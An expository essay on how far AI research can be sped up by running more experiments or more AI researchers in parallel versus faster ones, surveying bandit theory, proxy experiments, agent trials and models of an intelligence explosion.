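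The groups have to grow quickly for this to work. With three rounds, the first group has about 2,700 patients, the second 136,000 and the third the rest. If the treatments differ a lot, the difference shows up in the first group, before many patients have had the worse one. If the difference is too small to notice after 2,700 patients, it is below roughly 1/√2,700, or 0.02 (with noise of about 1 per patient). Using the worse treatment for the whole second group would then reduce the total benefit by at most 136,000 × 0.02, or about 2,700. The same reasoning applies to the third group, so the worse treatment either goes to few patients or does little harm to each.

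*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of options, showing that more options require more trials but not more rounds. It also proved that about log log T rounds are necessary, and that choosing the group sizes during the experiment hardly helps.

If one option is better by a fixed margin, a fully sequential policy does much better than in the worst case, and its regret grows only with log T. Matching it takes about log T rounds, where T is the number of trials. For a million trials, log T is about 14. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that rounds beyond a constant multiple of log T reduce regret by at most a constant factor.

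Similar results exist for Bayesian optimization, where trying one setting also gives information about similar ones. *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) proves that working in batches increases total regret only by a constant factor, regardless of batch size. *Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* (Contal, Buffoni and colleagues, 2013) proves that if a round takes the same time regardless of its size, batches of K improve the bound on regret by about √K, or a factor of four for sixteen experiments per round.

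In practice, however, most batch methods become less efficient as batches grow, according to *Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). This doesn't contradict the theorems, because a constant factor can be large and real searches are often short.

### When results create new options

The bandit results show that running more experiments at once can replace almost all feedback between runs when a researcher can list the options in advance, as is often the case in hyperparameter tuning. But a failed run may reveal a bug, and fixing it may reveal a second problem whose fix nobody could have listed at the start.

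Suppose a lock has 60 dials with ten positions each. A dial clicks when it is in the right position, and only then can the next one turn. Trying positions one at a time takes at most 600 attempts. A million attempts in parallel can cover every combination of the next six dials, so the lock opens in ten rounds. With a billion attempts per round, it still takes seven. Opening it in a single round would take 10⁶⁰ attempts.

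Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this limit. They consider tasks with H stages, where each of A possible actions can lead to new situations. To keep regret close to the sequential rate over K attempts, an algorithm needs at least about

H / log_A(K) + log log K

rounds. The second term is the same as for bandits. The first comes from having to explore one stage before reaching the next, and extra attempts reduce it only through a logarithm.

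Some research problems are probably more like the lock than the clinical trial. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. They have to identify, build and test improvements, probably several times over, and no number of extra engineers can double it in ten minutes.

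He also responds to the suggestion that enough chips could run every possible AI experiment at once. Even with one bit per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. That is too many to try them all, but researchers only need to try the experiments that look promising. The number of rounds they need depends on how far ahead they can guess. Zhang and colleagues' theorem describes the worst case, in which nothing about one stage helps to predict the next.

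### Shorter experiments

The other way to speed up research is to shorten each round. Putting more chips on each run does this up to a point, but leaves fewer chips for other runs. Li and colleagues estimated this trade-off for an image classifier that took 24 days to train on one GPU of the time. Sixteen GPUs working at 75% efficiency could train it in two days. With 128 GPUs, a developer could train 128 versions in one 24-day round, or a total of 96 versions over twelve two-day rounds. The second plan runs a quarter fewer trials, but gives the developer eleven chances to use earlier results when choosing what to train next.

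Every run still has a minimum length, however many chips share it, so developers do most of their experiments on *proxies*, which are smaller models trained on less data. Ten rounds of three-month runs would take two and a half years, while ten rounds of one-day proxy runs take ten days, plus one full run at the end. Developers can also train small models of several sizes at the same time, in a single round, then fit a scaling law to the results and extrapolate to the large model.

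Small runs can give the wrong answer. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 ways of selecting and mixing training data, first with a 125-million-parameter proxy and then with a billion-parameter model whose hyperparameters they had tuned separately for each dataset. When the proxy used a standard learning rate, the two rankings differed widely. In one comparison on the small model alone, a slightly higher learning rate reversed which of two datasets was better.

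They explain this using a single gradient step, which changes the loss by about −aη + ½bη², where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data matches the test data, and b measures curvature. Suppose one dataset has a = 10 and b = 100, and another has a = 8 and b = 40. The first reduces the loss more at η = 0.01 (0.095 against 0.078), but the second reduces it more at η = 0.1 (0.6 against 0.5).

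A very low learning rate makes the curvature term negligible. When Wang and colleagues reduced the proxy's learning rate at least thirtyfold, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95. The proxies then trained poorly, but their ranking of the datasets was reliable. The largest models in these tests had only about a billion parameters, and the supporting proof covers a much simpler kind of model.

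The size gap itself may be a smaller problem. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data mostly affected the proxy and the large model in similar ways, even when the proxy was 175 times smaller. Proxies 370 times smaller tended to predict poorly. Wang's proxies were only eight times smaller than the target and still failed at the standard learning rate, so a careless comparison can mislead more than a large gap in size. Such a mistake can also waste time, since it may show up only after the full run.

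### AI agents as experimenters

AI agents now run such searches themselves. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them. On two medical datasets, it ran 100 experiments one at a time in about eight hours. It ran 500 in about the same time when it worked in batches of five, with no fewer surprising findings. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that worked in parallel from a shared record of results. In each cycle, an agent's few basic ideas yielded about 25 candidate settings on average.

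The most informative comparison is in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 30 machine-learning competitions. Each agent had its own GPU. Whenever an agent became free, a central program gave it a promising earlier solution to improve, or two to combine. In the control, eight agents started every solution from scratch and shared nothing. The table shows the average percentile the agents would have reached among the competition entrants, with an uncertainty of about 3.5 points.

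| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4, building on shared results | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8, building on shared results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, starting from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents did as well in three hours as one did in 24, using half as many GPU-hours. Eight agents without feedback started fast, but by the end they were hardly better than a single agent that could build on its own work. Going from four agents to eight made no clear difference after the first day.

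Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, in which the score depends on the logarithm of the number of agents multiplied by the logarithm of the time. According to the formula, matching eight agents working for 72 hours would take about 21 agents in 24 hours, 1,400 in three hours or 670,000 in one hour. These figures are extrapolated from runs with at most eight agents. They also chose a formula in which enough agents can reach a perfect score in any length of time, so the fit can't show whether some minimum time is needed.

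Sharing results helps only if the results are trustworthy. When eight agents measured their own scores, bugs and lucky splits of the data misled the search. These agents reached 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, far below the agents whose solutions all went through the same hidden test.

Agents must also be able to manage parallel work. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a test in which agents could launch several training jobs at once. One agent started three jobs, got back empty logs and ended with a score of zero in all 11 repetitions. Overall, the agents spent their time on coordination failures and did worse than when they ran jobs in sequence.

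Parallel trials may be the only practical way to speed up experiments with physical robots, since a faster chip doesn't make a robot arm move faster. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controls its own robot, tests its own hypothesis and copies successful training recipes from the others. Adding more agents, each with its own robot, greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable recipe.

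## More AI researchers or faster ones

If AI agents could do all the research at an AI company, the company could use its inference chips to run either more agents at standard speed or fewer agents that think faster. In the usual models of automated research, doubling the number of agents helps less than doubling their thinking speed.

### The parallelization penalty

The standard model of research labour is

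pace of research = constant × s × N^λ

where N is the number of researchers working at the same time, s is how fast each one thinks, and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is below 1, doubling N less than doubles the pace. This shortfall is the *parallelization penalty*. Economists attribute it to researchers "stepping on toes", since two teams may pursue the same idea without knowing it.

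Research speeds up in proportion to thinking speed, with no exponent to reduce the gain, but only if everything else in the lab, including the experiments, speeds up by the same factor. If the whole lab runs twice as fast, the same people have the same discussions in the same order, and a year's work takes six months.

| λ | Gain from twice as many researchers | Gain from 50 times as many | Increase in researchers that matches thinking 50 times faster |
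|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 17,700 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 680 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 15.5 | 270 times |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 50 times |

There is little evidence for any of the values below 1. The 0.4 comes from an online discussion, where the person who used it said it was about the harshest penalty he had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence for it. Kannegieter, a forum writer, discusses simulations that use 0.7. Even a well-measured exponent for human teams might not apply to AI agents, which can share their notes instantly but tend to have the same ideas.

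The exponent λ affects how much a company should pay for speed. Suppose a fast agent costs c times as much to run as a standard one. With a fixed budget, the company can run only 1/c as many, so fast agents are better if the speedup exceeds c^λ. Fast modes now offer up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. If that price reflects the cost, fast agents are better for every λ in the table. At the sixfold price Anthropic first charged, they would be better with λ = 0.4 (6^λ ≈ 2.0) but worse with λ = 0.6 (6^λ ≈ 2.9).

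### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI fully automates AI research at one company. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system thinks 30 times faster than a human. Research labour rises 900-fold, but the chips available for experiments stay the same.

Their model gives labour an exponent α = 0.5, so even a pure speed-up of thought has diminishing returns when compute is fixed. The parallelization penalty, with λ = 0.6, comes on top of that for the extra researchers:

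- 30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8 times the pace
- 30 times the thinking speed: 30^0.5 = 5.5 times the pace
- both together: 15 times the pace

Removing the compute limit would raise the combined gain from 15 to about 230, while removing the parallelization penalty would raise it only to 30. The result is very sensitive to α, ranging from 5 with α = 0.3 to 45 with α = 0.7. Davidson and Houlden compare this calculation with surveys and other estimates, and settle on an initial speedup between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

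Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on another number, r, which is how many times software doubles in quality when the cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. They estimate r from past progress and adjust it for the conditions after automation, which gives a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The parallelization penalty is part of r, because r = λα/β, where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With the same α and β, a smaller λ therefore makes acceleration less likely. But the simulation draws r separately from the penalty, and for any given r the penalty affects only how quickly the pace changes. Each doubling of software multiplies the time for the next one by

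2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p = λα. With r = 1.2 and their median p of 0.3, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. At the top of their range for p, 0.6, it takes 6.7% less. (In the full simulation, r also falls as software approaches its limits.)

They estimate about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

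### The slow-corporations argument

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question by imagining a company with much less labour than today's instead of much more. They compare three hypothetical companies with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
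| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Similar to today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total GPU-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times faster than humans. For them, one calendar year is like 50 years of work, and the chips seem 50 times slower.

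SlowCorp has only a week to think, a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and no outstanding people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as much time as NormalCorp, which is about the same ratio as between NormalCorp and SlowCorp, and it has 50 times the staff. They infer that automation should speed up progress at least about tenfold, and their best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do terribly but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why the two comparisons differ.

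Davidson and Houlden's exponents give nearly the same numbers. If we ignore staff quality, NormalCorp is 50^0.5 × 5^0.3, or about 11, times faster than SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp is 50^0.5 × 50^0.3, or about 23, times faster than NormalCorp. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because both sets of numbers depend on judgement and Davidson and Houlden cite the slow-corporations argument to support their own estimate.

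One objection is that SlowCorp looks worse than it should because today's research methods suit today's mix of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 GPUs per researcher, while NormalCorp has 2,500. If the industry had always had SlowCorp's ratio, it would have automated more of its experiments and learned to finish large training runs in days. A reply is that the compute used in AI research has already grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so research can evidently work with very different mixes. But that growth took more than a decade, and the change at AutomatedCorp would be much more sudden.

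### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

If the exponent λ is constant, enough researchers can reach any pace. With λ = 0.6 and no compute limit, about 74 million times as many researchers would do a year's research in ten minutes. Trammell considers such extrapolations implausible. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the total effort available and the amount that current *parallelization technology* can put to use. He means whatever helps people or agents divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. His examples include an accurate factory simulator and Anthropic's software for running teams of agents.

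What happens after automation depends on how quickly this ceiling rises. The table assumes, using invented numbers, that each doubling of the level of technology triples the number of AI researchers and that each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. It also assumes that the ceiling limits research from the start whenever it rises more slowly than the number of researchers.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of technology | Change in the growth rate with each doubling | Growth rate after five doublings |
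|---|---|---|
| 3 times or more | 1.5 times | 7.6 times the original |
| 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 times | none | the same |

If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research effort, the conventional prediction of an explosion holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the level of technology, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

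Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited past progress more than the ceiling did. If so, historical growth rates are weak evidence of where the ceiling is. That is a problem for Davidson and Houlden's r, which comes largely from such data. Slow past growth would still be evidence against an explosion in both models, but fast growth would no longer be enough to predict one.

Trammell doesn't estimate where the ceiling is, and he expects automation to raise it, perhaps by a lot. New AI agents can start with the same parameters and context as existing ones, so they don't need years of training to join a project. He claims only that the ceiling could delay or prevent an explosion.

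### Faster thought with equally slow experiments

Faster thinking needs no extra agents, so it avoids the coordination problem, but it doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Suppose a project takes 12 months, with six spent thinking and writing code and six waiting for experiments. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the project would still take six months, so the pace would only double. The table applies Amdahl's law to other cases.

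| Share of time waiting for experiments | Thinking 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

This weakens the slow-corporations argument, because SlowCorp could do terribly even if AutomatedCorp gained little. In the 12-month project, thinking 50 times more slowly would make the work take 25.5 times as long, while thinking 50 times faster would not quite double the pace.

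Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate doubts about the value of faster thinking. They imagine aliens whose researchers think 50 times more slowly than humans. These aliens could have the same doubts, and they would be wrong. The two see no particular reason why the gains should run out at human speed.

In the example, the aliens would spend 98% of the project thinking and humans spend 50%, so faster thought would help the aliens much more. The gain therefore depends on how long projects wait for experiments, which a company can measure. *ENPIRE* proposes a similar measure for robot research, the share of total time the robot spends running experiments. If that share were 80% and the agents did no thinking during the experiments, faster agents could speed up the research by at most 25%.

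The share isn't fixed, though, because researchers who think faster can also plan better experiments. Suppose the six months of waiting are six experiments of one month each. If extra thought makes three of them unnecessary and better code halves the duration of the rest, then with infinitely fast thinking the whole project takes six weeks, which is eight times the original pace. Researchers could also work on other projects while they wait. That would increase total output if there were enough chips, but it wouldn't finish any one project sooner.

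Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked about the same scenario Davidson and Houlden use, with 30 copies of each employee thinking 30 times faster. The researchers expected overall progress to be 2 to 20 times faster, and most considered the time it takes to run experiments the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of jobs waiting for compute.

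The interviewees expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. But some techniques work only at large scale. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3, might not improve the much smaller GPT-2. Forethought found the interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews date from March 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

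More efficient algorithms could make experiments shorter. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that past progress has steadily reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could get faster as research accelerates. Davidson and Houlden tested this by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace doubled, under this assumption it has to double six times, with the extra doubling used to shorten training. Adding this requirement barely changed their results. But their test assumes that every efficiency gain can be used to shorten runs, and a gain that leaves the number of gradient steps unchanged can't shorten a run below the total latency of those steps.

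### Whether labour can replace compute

More thought is most useful if it can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which shows how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the scarce input increasingly limits the result. The table shows how much adding labour increases total research effort when compute is fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight. It leaves out the parallelization penalty.

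| σ | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 |

With σ = 0.5, the formula is identical to Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume σ = 1. The choice of σ makes little difference for small increases in labour, but for a 900-fold increase it changes the result by a factor of more than 100.

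Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. When they measured compute as the total used for research, σ came out at about 2.6, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, σ came out at −0.1. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Whitfill, Wu and Trammell, calls these findings inconclusive.

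The two results differ because compute got cheaper while the largest experiments got more expensive. Which result is right depends on how well small experiments predict how large models behave. The data aren't enough to decide between them, especially since Whitfill and Wu had to guess many wages and assumed the same ratio of research to training compute for every company and year.

Such bottlenecks are probably also stronger in some fields than in others. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, lists three factors that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. An AI that greatly speeds up half the tasks may therefore help little if the other half still proceeds at the old pace.

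### How much copies duplicate each other's work

Whether extra copies help depends partly on how discoveries happen. If a discovery is a matter of luck and would take one researcher 100 days on average, one of 100 researchers searching independently will make it after about a day, so λ is effectively 1. But if the discovery takes 100 days of steady reasoning in which each step depends on the last, 100 copies that all start from the beginning will finish together on day 100, and λ is 0.

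*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes the second view of new architectures and theoretical ideas. It argues that insight is fundamentally serial and that extra agents can speed up only routine work, such as tuning hyperparameters. An AI that thought 100 times faster than a human could still produce a year's worth of insights in under four days. The paper's model assumes that novel work can't be shared, so its conclusion that insight is serial isn't independent evidence for a λ near zero. The luck example shows how that assumption could fail.

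Identical copies may also fail to search independently. One reader of the slow-corporations argument worried that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times. Trammell similarly suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the similarity of today's AI agents a severe limitation, but thinks developers could reduce it by training them differently.

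Giving AI researchers different roles seems to help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a system in which several AI researchers share their results and specialize in different kinds of work. The GPU programs they optimized ran in 1.9 to 27.5% less time than those from agents that worked independently, and in 1.3 to 33.9% less time than those from agents that shared results but had no special roles. These figures measure program quality, so they don't show how much sooner a larger team would finish.

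### Trials with different numbers of agents

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents running in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks. On AHC014, a programming-contest problem, the average best score rose by 21%. There was no gain on the task closest to AI research, which was to improve the training of a small language model. The parallel agents' progress also slowed as their sessions grew longer, and on AHC014 they improved their score by only 1.2% in the second half of the budget.

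Communication between agents didn't prevent this plateau. Progress picked up again when the agents discarded their old sessions, so some of the apparent diminishing returns may come from long contexts rather than parallel work. *ResearchGym* found that individual agents plateaued too, typically after about nine hours. After that they mostly retried, debugged and repeated similar experiments. A faster agent that behaved this way would reach its plateau sooner without necessarily getting any further.

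The formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their machine-learning competitions implies a value of λ for each cut in the time allowed:

| Change in time | Change in agents that keeps the score the same | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours to 24 | 8 to 21 | 1.1 |
| 24 hours to 3 | 21 to 1,400 | 0.5 |
| 3 hours to 1 | 1,400 to 670,000 | 0.2 |

The falling exponent fits Trammell's objection to extrapolating a constant exponent, but it has to fall as the number of agents grows because the formula uses the logarithm of that number. The values are extrapolated from at most eight agents, and they show how much forecasts depend on the choice of formula, not where a real limit lies.

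### Evidence from AI companies

A company can use AI for every task and still gain little from doubling the number of agents, so wide use alone is weak evidence about the size of the parallelization penalty. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about the automation of AI research, notes that leading companies increasingly use AI throughout their research and that some observers see this as a sign that full automation is coming.

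Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI already improves research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to this score, and they estimate that doubling research effort roughly doubles that efficiency. For progress to sustain itself this way, each 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

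Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point. That is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, but they think the gain has been rising and say their model doesn't rule out such an acceleration soon. They also stress that the relevant elasticities may change, so an acceleration could begin and then fade when people, compute or data became scarce.

The calculation combines more, faster and smarter agents into one number, so it can't show which matters most. AI companies have better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but they found no public figures on what AI companies spend on inference for research.

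### Experiments that could measure the penalty

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, with AI agents as a cheaper substitute for human staff. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Under Davidson and Houlden's median values, with λ applied to both compute and labour as in their main equation, the answers would be 23%, 23% and 52%. Answers of 5% for researchers and 40% for compute would suggest a serious compute bottleneck. To compare faster researchers with more researchers, companies would also need to ask managers about researchers who think twice as fast.

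Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined research problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The results would show at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work or cause coordination problems. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much investing in such software changes that size, which is what his three cases depend on.

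The design has to separate the penalty for working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. Suppose ten agents find twice as many improvements in a week as one agent does. This could be because of the parallelization penalty or because later improvements are harder to find. Comparing how long one agent and ten agents take to reach the same target would help. If ten agents reached it 2.5 times sooner, λ would be about 0.4 over that range. Running ten agents on a faster version of the model, with the same chips for experiments, would show how much thinking speed adds.

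Trammell also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT training. If the improvements work independently, many researchers could have found them at the same time. If each became useful only after an earlier one, researchers probably had to find them in sequence, so a larger team would not have finished much sooner.
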